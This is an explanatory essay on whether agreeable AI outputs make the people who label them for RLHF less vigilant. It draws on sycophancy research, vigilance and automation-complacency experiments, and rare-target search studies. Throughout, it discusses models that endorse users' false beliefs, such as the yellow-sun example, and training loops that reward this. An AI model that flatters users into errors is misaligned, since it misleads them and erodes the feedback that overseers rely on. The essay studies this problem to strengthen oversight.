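# Do agreeable AI outputs make the people who label them less vigilant?

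## How people label model outputs, and why agreeable ones might dull their attention

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters, who may be paid annotators, professional reviewers or ordinary users, compare or score the outputs, and developers use those labels to shape the next version. The method depends on raters noticing what is wrong with an output. A person who reads hundreds of pleasant, compliant answers may stop looking carefully for bad ones, and training may then reinforce the flaws they miss.

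### One label and where it goes

Suppose a user writes that the sun is yellow when seen from space and asks for a comment. One response politely agrees and gives plausible reasons. The other explains that the sun looks white from space. A rater has a few minutes to pick the better response. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran a task much like this with 266 misconceptions, including the yellow sun. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of responses. They saw only the prompt and the two responses, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

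The researchers also made the agreeing responses hard to recognize as deceptive. They prompted a model to write subtly deceptive paragraphs, generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. So a crowdworker who chose the agreeing response may have been careless, or may have read every word and been fooled. Much of the difficulty in studying this subject is that the label is the same in both cases.

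The usual account of how labels are used in training has three stages, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. In the first stage, labellers wrote good answers, and the developers trained a language model to imitate them. In the second, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for the same prompt. The developers split each ranking into preference pairs, each consisting of two responses and a record of which one the labeller preferred. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the rejected one (under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between them sets the predicted odds of a labeller's choice). In the third stage, the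 language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce higher-scoring ones, with a penalty for moving too far from its first-stage behaviour.

The label about the sun therefore enters at the second stage and takes effect at the third, when no person reads the responses. If the rater chose the agreeing response, the label makes the reward model slightly more likely to score agreement above correction, and this can also affect its scores on similar prompts.

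Developers can also repeat the last two stages, collecting new comparisons on the newest model. Ouyang and colleagues did a little of this, though most of their comparisons came from first-stage models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic retrained their models roughly weekly for about five weeks and put each new version in front of crowdworkers. At one point, around 20 prolific crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data, and the company kept working with the ones it judged best. So some people probably rated successive models trained partly on their own earlier choices.

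Companies keep partly secret how much of this labeling people still do. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version November 2026) treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. AI systems now supply some of the preference labels too, and the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Human labels still matter, though. According to Lambert, professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models, and many applications collect comparisons or thumbs-up ratings from their users.

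### The hypothesis in four links

The worry about attention is really a chain of claims:

1. Training makes a model's outputs more agreeable.
2. Raters who see mostly agreeable outputs check them less closely.
3. The labels of those raters shift towards agreement.
4. The reward model learns the shift, and the next language model agrees more.

The fourth link feeds back into the first. No known study tests the whole chain, and a study that supports one link may provide no evidence for the others.

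The second link distinguishes this hypothesis from the better-known worry about sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. Sycophancy can arise without tired or trusting raters. Sharma and colleagues found that raters already somewhat favoured responses that matched the user's views, and raters with a constant mild preference for agreement could keep producing agreeable models for years without becoming less attentive. Under the hypothesis here, the same rater judges an output of the same quality more leniently after long exposure to agreeable outputs than before. Establishing this requires evidence of how the rater judged outputs before the exposure.

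The third link also doesn't follow automatically from the second. A rater who has stopped checking might choose at random, pick the longer response, or always click on the left. Random choices add noise to the data without biasing it. Inattention would bias the data toward agreement only if it led raters to favour agreeable responses in particular. There is a reasonable argument that it would, because raters can see at a glance that the yellow-sun response is friendly but need effort to find its error.

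Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that collecting more labels averages out changes in raters' states if those changes are independent and centred on a stable preference. If the changes push judgements in one direction, averaging doesn't remove them, however many labels the developer collects, and the reward model fits them. The paper is about stress and distressing material rather than pleasant outputs, and it offers a hypothesis and an audit plan without data, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on what causes the shift.

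Rater drift is a familiar problem. Lambert mentions that preferences can shift when a person labels many examples in sequence, although the modelling treats each label as independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in preference data and gives calibration tasks and periodic audits as remedies. Neither specifies the direction of the drift. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the standard pipeline assumes that each rater has a preference and that the task captures it. They consider this reasonable when the criteria are clear, the rater's attitudes are stable and the interface doesn't distort them. Many comparisons between a plainly good response and a plainly bad one probably meet these conditions. It is less clear that they hold when a rater compares a charming wrong answer with a dry correct one,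 at least if the rater doesn't know the answer.

Bai and colleagues may have found a sign that the outputs workers have already seen affect how they label new ones. When their crowdworkers compared some weaker models, the scores bunched closer together than in an earlier experiment. The researchers attributed this mainly to a change in how they sampled the responses, but they also suggested that the workers' expectations might have changed, since by then they were mostly seeing better models. Even if that second explanation is right, it doesn't favour the hypothesis, because people used to good models may have become stricter and found all the weak ones equally poor.

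### Agreeable to whom?

The yellow-sun response is agreeable in three senses. It agrees with the user in the transcript. It may also please the rater, either because the rater shares the user's view or because the response is nice to read. And someone who can't look the matter up would see no fault in it.

An output can easily have one of these properties without the others. Computer code that runs and looks tidy shows no visible fault, though it endorses nobody's beliefs. A response can flatter a user whose opinions the rater strongly dislikes. The properties also suggest different mechanisms. Endorsement and pleasure affect what a rater likes, while the absence of visible faults affects vigilance, meaning sustained attention to rare and unpredictable flaws. When few faults are visible, the rater goes for long stretches with nothing to catch. The second link depends most on this last mechanism,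 but most research on sycophancy concerns endorsement.

Paid annotators often judge replies that agree with someone other than themselves. The roughly 40 contractors who labelled data for Ouyang and colleagues mostly did not write the prompts and had to infer what the user wanted. The crowdworkers of Sharma and colleagues were not recruited for holding the misconceptions they read about, and the researchers expected this independence to make the feedback more reliable. But under the procedure of Bai and colleagues, the crowdworker wrote the message, read two replies and chose one, so a reply that agreed with the user also agreed with the rater. The same is true when someone clicks a thumbs-up in a chat product. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses, given the risk of sycophancy.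 Separating the two jobs is harder for long conversations, because somebody has to keep them going in real time.

Whether a rater has made a mistake may also depend on whose judgement they are supposed to give. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have authority, as representatives of the public, to settle how the system should behave. A rater who picks the yellow-sun response has made a mistake if the job was to supply evidence about facts, but this is less obvious if the job was simply to say which response people should get.

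Instructions can also change how labellers judge outputs. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when criteria conflicted during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but expected little fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred responses containing dead web links. Some apparent lapses in scrutiny may therefore be checks that labellers were never asked to make.

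### Hits, misses and the two ways to approve more

Once there is a standard for what counts as a flaw, signal detection theory offers a way to measure how well a rater applies it. A hit is a flawed output that the rater correctly flags, and a miss is a flawed output that the rater lets through. A false alarm is a sound output that the rater flags anyway. Write H for the share of flawed outputs the rater flags, and FA for the share of sound outputs the rater flags. Then:

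d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the rater tells flawed outputs from sound ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the rater needs before calling an output flawed, so a higher c means a more lenient rater.

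Suppose a rater sees 100 flawed outputs and 100 sound ones, and flags 84 of the flawed and 16 of the sound. That gives a d' of about 2 and a c of 0. A month later, the rater flags 69 of the flawed and 31 of the sound. c is still 0, but d' has halved to about 1, so the rater has become worse at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. Because the rater approved 100 of the 200 outputs both times, someone watching only the approval rate would have missed the decline.

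Suppose instead that the rater comes to flag 50 of the flawed outputs and 2 of the sound ones. Sensitivity is still about 2, but c has risen to about 1. The rater can tell flawed outputs from sound ones as well as before but now approves more of the doubtful ones, so approvals rise from 100 to 148. Lost scrutiny could take either form, or both.

Preference pairs need a small adjustment, since the rater has to choose one response. In a mixed pair, one response agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it, so rejecting the agreeing response is a hit. To get a false-alarm rate, a researcher also needs pairs in which the user is right and the agreeing response is the sound one. A rise in c then means a stronger lean towards agreement, whether or not the user is right. The 266 items of Sharma and colleagues are all meant to be misconceptions, so they yield only hits and misses.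 A low score on them could mean either that the rater can't tell true from false or that the rater leans towards agreement.

### Five reasons why approval might rise

A rising approval rate is easy to measure, but lost scrutiny is only one possible explanation for it. The outputs may also have improved. If the share of flawed outputs falls from 20% to 5%, the first rater above, who flags 84% of flawed outputs and 16% of sound ones, will go from approving about 70% of outputs to about 81% without becoming any less vigilant.

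Justified trust is harder to rule out, because here the rater really does become more lenient, and ought to. If p is the share of flawed outputs and a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the criterion that keeps total cost lowest is

c = ln[(1 − p) / (k·p)] / d'

For a rater with a sensitivity (d') of 2 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, the best criterion (c) is about 0.7 when 20% of outputs are flawed and about 1.5 when 5% are. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion in the 5% case drops to about 0.3. So a rise in leniency counts as complacency only if it exceeds what the real failure rate and the harm of a missed failure justify. Similarly, a reviewer may be right to save time by skimming the work of a very reliable source, even though skimming lowers their sensitivity.

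Errors may also become harder to see as a model improves, because the obvious mistakes disappear first. This lowers d' even for a rater who is trying just as hard. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices less accurately when both responses in a pair scored highly. One of several explanations they gave is that telling good responses apart may take more skill. Researchers can hold difficulty constant by using the same seeded flaws, known errors hidden among ordinary items, early and late in the labeling.

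Fatigue can also make labellers less attentive, whether or not the model is agreeable. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled texts by sentiment in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, clearly for two annotators and weakly for the third. Runs of five or more became more common in the same late batches where agreement between annotators fell fastest. Three people is a small sample, and long runs are only an indirect sign of inattention. Still, if labelling sentiment can make people less attentive, a rater who approves one output after another may just be tired.

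A study can attribute a drop in checking to lost scrutiny only after accounting for the other four explanations. A good test would give raters the same seeded flaws before and after a long run of agreeable outputs, and compare them with raters who did an equal amount of work on rougher outputs. The drop in checking would also have to be larger than the failure rate warrants. Existing preference data rarely allow anything close to this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the datasets open to analysis typically contain the prompts, the responses and the rater's choice, often with timestamps, but usually not the time spent on the task, the breaks taken or what the rater had seen before. The most direct evidence for the second link therefore comes from other jobs in which people watch for rare failures.

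## Laboratory studies of watching for rare failures

During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips that marked German submarines. They had plenty of training and an obvious motive to do well, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory.

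Mackworth's participants watched a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps, and had to report the occasional double step. Noyes writes in a short history of this research that, as the session went on, people typically caught fewer double steps and took longer to report the ones they caught. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from a book on the workload of tank crews, puts the loss at about 10% after half an hour, with a slower decline over the rest of the two-hour session. Other researchers have since found the same pattern, called the vigilance decrement, in a wide range of tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

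Mackworth also found that shorter shifts, breaks and feedback improved performance, and that amphetamines did so temporarily. If a break restores a rater's attention, the decrement within each session can't by itself make the same rater more lenient in March than in January. But it could still make labels from late in each session worse.

It's also not clear that observers get worse at seeing signals. As time passes, they report fewer false signals as well as fewer real ones. In many experiments their sensitivity (d') holds steady while their criterion (c) rises, perhaps because people start by expecting too many signals and gradually learn the true rate. According to the same review, sensitivity falls mainly in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to make out, events come quickly or people have to hold something in memory. Checking a long response against a long prompt taxes memory,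 though a rater, unlike a radar operator, can usually scroll back.

According to the review, people also detect fewer signals, and the decrement gets steeper, when the harmless events between signals come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. So a rater who hurries through ordinary answers may miss more flaws whatever the flaw rate. The review also reports that people who trained with frequent signals did better in later tests than people who trained with rare ones, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare. This is the finding in the older literature that comes closest to the claim that a history of agreeable outputs changes how a rater treats the next one.

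### Supervising a machine that fails at a steady rate

Mackworth's participants had to find every signal themselves. A rater's position is a bit different, because raters check the work of a system that usually gets it right. Pilots supervising an autopilot are in much the same position, and the best-known experiment on this kind of supervision is reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993).

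Forty people worked through four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a 1992 technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes in detail what appears to be the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments, with 24 adults. Each participant used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the middle of a window, and switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. Sixteen times in every 10 minutes, at unpredictable moments, the pointer on one of four gauges beside these tasks shifted away from its normal position. If the automated routine caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer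 fixed the problem within four seconds. If it missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

For some participants, the routine caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes. The researchers told all participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched the routine off and changed nothing else.

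In the first 10 minutes, the two groups caught about equally many of the routine's misses. In every later block, the group with varying reliability did significantly better. After the fourth block it was catching more than 80% of the misses, while detection in the constant group stayed low. Before the main experiment, both groups had monitored the gauges by hand about equally well. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) report in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that the detection rate in the 1993 paper's manual condition was over 70%. When the routine stopped working entirely, the constant group improved but never caught up with the other group.

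The result that matters most for the hypothesis about raters surprised the researchers. When the routine's reliability was constant, it made no significant difference whether it missed 2 of every 16 faults or 7 of every 16. In the 100 minutes before the shutdown, participants with the more reliable routine had 20 missed faults to find. Those with the less reliable one had 70, and so had far more reminders that the routine was fallible, but they still became complacent. Participants whose routine varied in reliability had only 45 to find and did much better.

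Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted an effect of constancy from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms an impression of a device on first use, and each later encounter that goes the same way reinforces it. On this account, sameness dulls people whatever the device's quality, so a model that is mediocre in the same way every day might lull its raters as much as an excellent one. Raters who get a newly trained model every week or so, as the crowdworkers of Bai and colleagues did, might stay more alert.

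A single null result is weak support for that conclusion. With 24 people spread over the conditions, each subgroup was so small that a real difference could have gone undetected. Both reliability levels were also low by the standards of aviation, or of a current language model answering easy questions. The experiment does establish fairly well that people given the same instructions and practice can differ greatly in how many failures they catch, depending only on how the failures are distributed over time.

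### Competing tasks

In the 1993 paper's other experiment, participants' only task was to monitor the gauges. They caught the routine's misses very efficiently, and equally well whether its reliability was constant or varied.

Parasuraman and Manzey built their later account around this contrast. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments of the intervening years and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. People direct their attention to the joystick and the pumps, where it has a visible effect, and away from the gauges, which seem not to need it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarizes eye-tracking studies consistent with this account, in which people who missed automation failures had looked at the automated display less than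 people who caught them. But complacency persisted when experimenters moved that display to the centre of the screen, so apparently people can have the gauges in view without monitoring them.

According to the technical report, both groups did about equally well at tracking and fuel management. This fits the account less well, because the constant group should have flown better if it had moved its attention to flying. The scores may have been too coarse to show a little extra effort, or the group may have shifted its attention from the gauges to something other than flying.

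The single-task result is the strongest laboratory evidence against the hypothesis about raters. Although comparing two responses appears to be one task, the rater may have to weigh helpfulness, tone, safety and truth, and anyone paid by the item also has to think about speed. Judging whether a response is pleasant gives an immediate answer, as moving a joystick does, whereas checking a fact usually confirms what the rater assumed. Attention might naturally drift towards the parts that give quick answers. These experiments don't address whether the parts of one judgement compete in the way that separate tasks do.

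### Why attention fades

Researchers disagree about what causes the decrement, and the explanations recommend different remedies.

The oldest idea is that attention draws on a limited supply, and keeping watch uses it up. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, describe "passive fatigue", in which even a dull task drains the supply because staying focused on it takes effort. They write about drivers of partly automated cars, who in one analysis had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, instead propose that the supply shrinks to fit the workload. A driver with little to do then has less attention available, and not enough when the car suddenly needs help.

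The remedy is rest under the depletion account, whereas Young and Stanton's account implies that giving people more to do should help. Some evidence supports giving people more to do. Several experimenters had people watch between 6 and 36 sources at once and found little or no decline over several hours, though the participants still missed many signals. Others found that watching three displays made the decline start sooner, or that extra mental work helped only up to a fairly low level. *Vigilance and Target Detection* does not resolve the conflict.

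A third explanation is that bored people's minds wander. In their review, Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency and mind wandering may be closely linked, with people who trust the machine paying less attention to it and thinking about unrelated things instead. This would explain why tracking and fuel management did not improve. They add that the effect might run the other way, with mind wandering making people complacent.

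The same three researchers then tested the idea in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018). Sixteen volunteers each supervised an autopilot steering a drone around obstacles, once with a reliable autopilot that chose the wrong side 5 times in 67 and once with a poor one that did so 27 times. The sessions took place on separate days and lasted about 50 minutes. Every couple of minutes, participants answered questions on a second screen about what they had just been thinking about, how far they trusted the system and how hard they were working.

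People trusted the good autopilot more than the poor one, with average ratings of 3.8 and 2.9 out of 5, but reliability had no detectable effect on how often their minds wandered to unrelated things. Unrelated thoughts became more common over time, rising from 30% of reports in the first 10 minutes to 47% in the last 10. These results count against the idea that trust causes mind wandering. However, sixteen people is a small sample for showing that an effect is absent, and the researchers suggest that complacency might need far longer than an hour to develop.

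The participants still did well, catching on average 23.4 of the poor autopilot's 27 errors and 4.6 of the good autopilot's 5. (The paper swaps the labels on these two results, but only the poor autopilot made 27 errors.) Their high detection rate agrees with the 1993 finding for people who have nothing else to do. They were also helped by an orange circle that appeared around any obstacle the drone was about to hit, whereas a chatbot's answer has no such marker around a false sentence.

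Participants also had to click a button twice for every obstacle to acknowledge the autopilot's actions, and they did so 98% or 99% of the time even though their minds wandered for a good part of the session. Steady clicking is therefore poor evidence of attention, which matters when a labelling company judges its workers by whether they keep submitting labels.

Most of these experiments don't separate the effect of time on the task from the effect of having nothing to do. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve people monitored a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of its actions followed a rule. The wait between actions varied from 8 to 92 seconds. Participants responded more slowly after long waits, in an analysis that controlled for time into the session.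 Long waits and time on the task were also associated with somewhat different changes in blinks and eye movements. If the distinction holds up in larger samples, a rater who is tired is in a different state from one who has had nothing to object to for a while, and a break would fix only the tiredness.

### When checking less is the right decision

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency" because "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". The passage is quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. They argued that nobody can watch everything at once, so even an operator who divides attention between several instruments in the best possible way will be looking elsewhere during some failures. A missed failure therefore does not by itself prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher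 has to work out how often the operator should have looked and then show that the operator looked less often than that.

The 1993 experiment measured what people caught but did not establish the best rate of looking. A later paper, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, attempts to calculate the best strategy for this type of simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation received a higher penalty for their monitoring than others did, so by this measure their neglect of the gauges was a mistake.

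That conclusion depends on the cost function, though, and in simpler situations reliability matters a great deal. Suppose checking an output properly takes $2 of a rater's time, a missed flaw does $50 of damage, and a check always finds the flaw if there is one. If p is the share of outputs with a flaw, a check is worth its price when

p × $50 > $2

which means when p is above 4%. With 1,000 outputs and a flaw rate of 10%, checking everything costs $2,000 and prevents $5,000 of damage. At 3%, it still costs $2,000 but prevents only $1,500. As a model improves from the first case to the second, a rater who stops checking is doing the right thing. (If checks find only 80% of flaws, the break-even point rises to 5%.)

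The calculation changes for a rater who doesn't pay for the damage. Suppose the developer audits a few labels, and each missed flaw costs the rater an average of $2.50 in lost bonuses or lost work. If each check still takes $2 worth of time, checking pays for the rater only when more than 80% of outputs have flaws. If the expected penalty per missed flaw is under $2, checking never pays. At a flaw rate of 10%, checking 1,000 outputs would take $2,000 worth of the rater's time to avoid $250 in penalties, so the rater will sensibly skip the checks. The developer, or whoever uses the resulting model, takes the $5,000 loss.

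Strictly speaking, this rater is complacent, because the harm is $50 no matter who bears it. But the rater's attention may be fine, and training or rest breaks would not help. The remedy is to pay raters for checking. Researchers who find raters skimming would need to know how those raters are paid before attributing the skimming to reduced vigilance.

The simple sum also leaves out that the rater has to know the flaw rate, and learns it by checking. Suppose a rater has learned that only 2% of outputs are flawed and therefore checks 1 in 20 to be safe. If a new version of the model has a flaw rate of 10%, this rater will go through 200 outputs on average before a check finds a flaw. By then, about 19 other flawed outputs will have been missed, at a cost of $950. A rater who checked everything would have found the first flaw after about 10 outputs. Checking less can be optimal while conditions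 stay the same, but it makes a change harder to notice. Developers deliberately change those conditions when they retrain a model on its raters' labels.

### Rare targets

In the experiments described so far, failures were uncommon but not rare. Even the more reliable routine in the flight simulation missed a fault every five minutes. Research on visual search has tested lower rates.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for a tool among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. The rarer tools were no harder to see, but people gave up the search sooner because they had learned that there was usually nothing to find.

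Michael Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected that many of these misses occurred because people who had pressed "absent" dozens of times in a row pressed it again even while seeing the target. In 2007 they let people take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. The effect returned in later work with harder images, more like X-rays of cluttered suitcases, so haste explains only some of it. A labelling interface without an undo button presumably collects some errors of this sort.

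In a larger series of experiments, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues used simulated baggage X-rays and measured false alarms as well as misses. As targets became rarer, misses rose and false alarms fell. This pattern indicates a shift in criterion, with little or no loss of sensitivity. People could still tell a suitcase with a weapon from one without, but they required more evidence before reporting a weapon. Several attempts to correct this with persuasion or nudges failed. Interrupting the search with short bursts of practice, in which targets were common and every answer got feedback, did help. Afterwards people kept a better criterion for a while, even with rare targets and no feedback. This fits the older finding that training with frequent signals carries over, and airport screening systems use a similar principle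 when they insert false images of weapons among real bags.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. This 2013 study is probably the most persuasive in the visual-search literature for the question about raters, because the readers were professionals and the stakes were high. The cases were the same in both conditions, and the main difference was how much cancer the radiologists expected to see.

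Moray's objection applies here as well. For a rater with a sensitivity of 2 who considers a miss exactly as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion rises from 0 when half of all outputs are flawed to about 2.3 when 1% are, and the share of flaws missed rises from 16% to about 90%. That policy is right given those values, since almost anything that looks slightly odd will turn out to be fine. Real searchers may well shift less than they ideally would. But in cancer screening, misses and false alarms aren't equally bad. If a miss is 99 times worse, the best criterion when 1% of outputs are flawed is 0 again, and any shift towards leniency is a mistake. Labelling instructions seldom include a number for how much worse a miss is.

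### Why rarity can also make people stricter

The evidence so far suggests that raters who seldom see a bad output will miss a larger share of them, but a well-known set of experiments found the opposite.

David Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots stayed at about half. For others, it gradually fell to 6%. As blue dots became rarer, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become less common or offered them money for staying consistent.

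The researchers then moved from colours to social and moral judgements. As threatening faces became rare, people started to see threat in faces they had previously thought neutral. In another experiment, participants read proposals for scientific studies and decided, as an ethics committee would, which to allow. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject kinds of proposals they had previously accepted. This task is much closer to labelling AI outputs than monitoring gauges or screening suitcases is, because participants read short texts and judged whether they were acceptable. If raters respond the same way, they will become pickier as models improve.

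Both effects seem to be real, and which one occurs depends partly on feedback. People usually found out whether they had been right in Wolfe's searches, but not in the dot experiments. Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues tested the effect of feedback directly in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021). When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target if they got feedback after each answer, and more willing if they didn't. Feedback teaches people that "no" is usually the right answer. Without it, they seem to judge each item against the ones they have recently seen, so a bluish purple dot looks blue after a run of purple ones.

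The other important difference is whether people have to find the target. A dot is in plain view, so they only have to decide what to call it. A knife in a suitcase is easy to identify once seen, but someone who stops looking too soon will miss it, and stricter standards won't help them notice it.

Labelling text combines features of both. Raters typically get little feedback on individual labels, and many of the qualities they judge, such as rudeness, vagueness or padding, are matters of degree that are obvious on a first reading. Levari's result should apply to these qualities, so raters used to polished outputs should become stricter about them. A wrong date or an invented reference is more like the knife, because finding it takes a deliberate search, and a rater who hasn't found anything for weeks will probably search less. The same person could therefore become stricter about style while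 checking facts less carefully, and an overall approval rate might not show either change.

The two effects could combine to push labels towards agreement. If a model is nearly always warm, rudeness becomes rare, and raters may widen their concept of it until a plain correction seems rude. Faced with a friendly response that endorses a user's mistake and a dry one that corrects it, they would mark down the correction for its tone and overlook the error in the other, while believing they had become more demanding. This is speculation, since the experiments on concept change used no such pairs, but a researcher could test it by showing raters the same pairs after a run of warm responses and after a run of blunt ones.

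### From gauges and suitcases to written answers

The effect of rarity probably carries over to text. It appears in radar watching, luggage screening and mammography, among both novices and professionals, and the likely cause is people's general tendency to set their standard of evidence by what they expect to find. The evidence for the effect of constancy is weaker because it depends heavily on one experimental design, but that effect doesn't seem specific to gauges either. The calculation of who bears the consequences of a miss applies to any kind of checking.

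The time scales of these studies are harder to apply to raters. The vigilance decrement develops over minutes, and the 1993 participants spent two hours in total with their automated routine, whereas the hypothesis about raters concerns weeks or months of exposure. The mammography study ran for nine months, but it compared two levels of prevalence and didn't test whether the readers got worse over time. Months of agreeable outputs might strengthen habits that can start within an hour, or raters might settle into a stable routine after the first day.

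Choosing between two AI responses also differs from monitoring in what the person has to do. Someone monitoring gauges who misses a failure does nothing. Similarly, a reviewer who sees no problem in AI-written work approves it. But a rater comparing two responses has to pick one even without having spotted the false claim. We can predict from the monitoring experiments that tired or trusting raters will overlook more flaws in such pairs, but not which response they will prefer.

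A laboratory failure is also unambiguous, because the experimenter knows whether the pointer is out of range. Competent raters may disagree about whether something in a written answer is a flaw, so a measured change in "misses" could be a change in what raters consider a flaw.

The participants in these experiments also had no reason to like the failures they were watching for, such as a drifting pointer or a tumour. An agreeable wrong answer contains something the rater can enjoy as well as an error to catch. Research on watching for rare failures therefore covers only one part of agreeableness, the lack of any visible reason to object.

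## Recruiters and programmers checking AI work in experiments

A recommendation or a block of code is harder to check than a gauge reading because it can look finished and convincing while being wrong, and the person who accepts it may never find out. In several experiments, researchers have planted errors in such AI work and counted how many people caught them.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

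In a much-discussed early experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 CVs each and decide whom to interview for a software job. The CVs came from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters to judge only maths ability, so every decision had a right answer.

Some recruiters worked alone. The others got recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 75%, 85% or 99% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. They practised with the algorithm on eight CVs, found out after each one whether they had decided correctly, and then judged 32 more without feedback. They could earn up to $20 for accuracy on top of an hourly wage averaging $40. The results below cover those 32 CVs and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

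| Algorithm's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per CV | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Dell'Acqua describes recruiters with the 85%-accurate algorithm as "falling asleep at the wheel". They followed its advice more often and spent about a third less time on each CV than those with the 75%-accurate one. They also made slightly fewer correct decisions, despite having better advice.

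However, they spent about as long on each CV as recruiters with no algorithm. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm took ten seconds longer than any other group. So mediocre advice may have made people work harder, rather than good advice making them lazy. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often recruiters clicked to open parts of a CV, which was the experiment's other measure of effort.

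The recruiters also showed no sign of becoming less attentive as the session went on. The time gap between the 75% and 85% groups shrank from about 13 seconds in the first 16 CVs to about 10 in the last 16, and accuracy held up in both groups. The recruiters seem to have decided early how much to rely on the algorithm, which isn't surprising since they had been told how good it was.

### How better advice can lead to worse decisions

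Dell'Acqua explains the result with a simple model. The algorithm's signal gives the recruiter a probability that the candidate is good. The recruiter can then follow the signal or pay a cost C, measured as a share of the value of a correct decision, to find out the truth. Checking is worthwhile when

C ≤ P(candidate is good) ≤ 1 − C

Outside that range, the algorithm is so likely to be right that a check costs more than it is worth.

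If the algorithm is useless, the recruiter checks every candidate and makes no mistakes. A perfect algorithm also leads to no mistakes, even though the recruiter checks nobody. Between these extremes, the recruiter skips some checks and some errors get through. Improving the algorithm makes each unchecked decision safer but also increases the number of unchecked decisions, so total errors can rise or fall.

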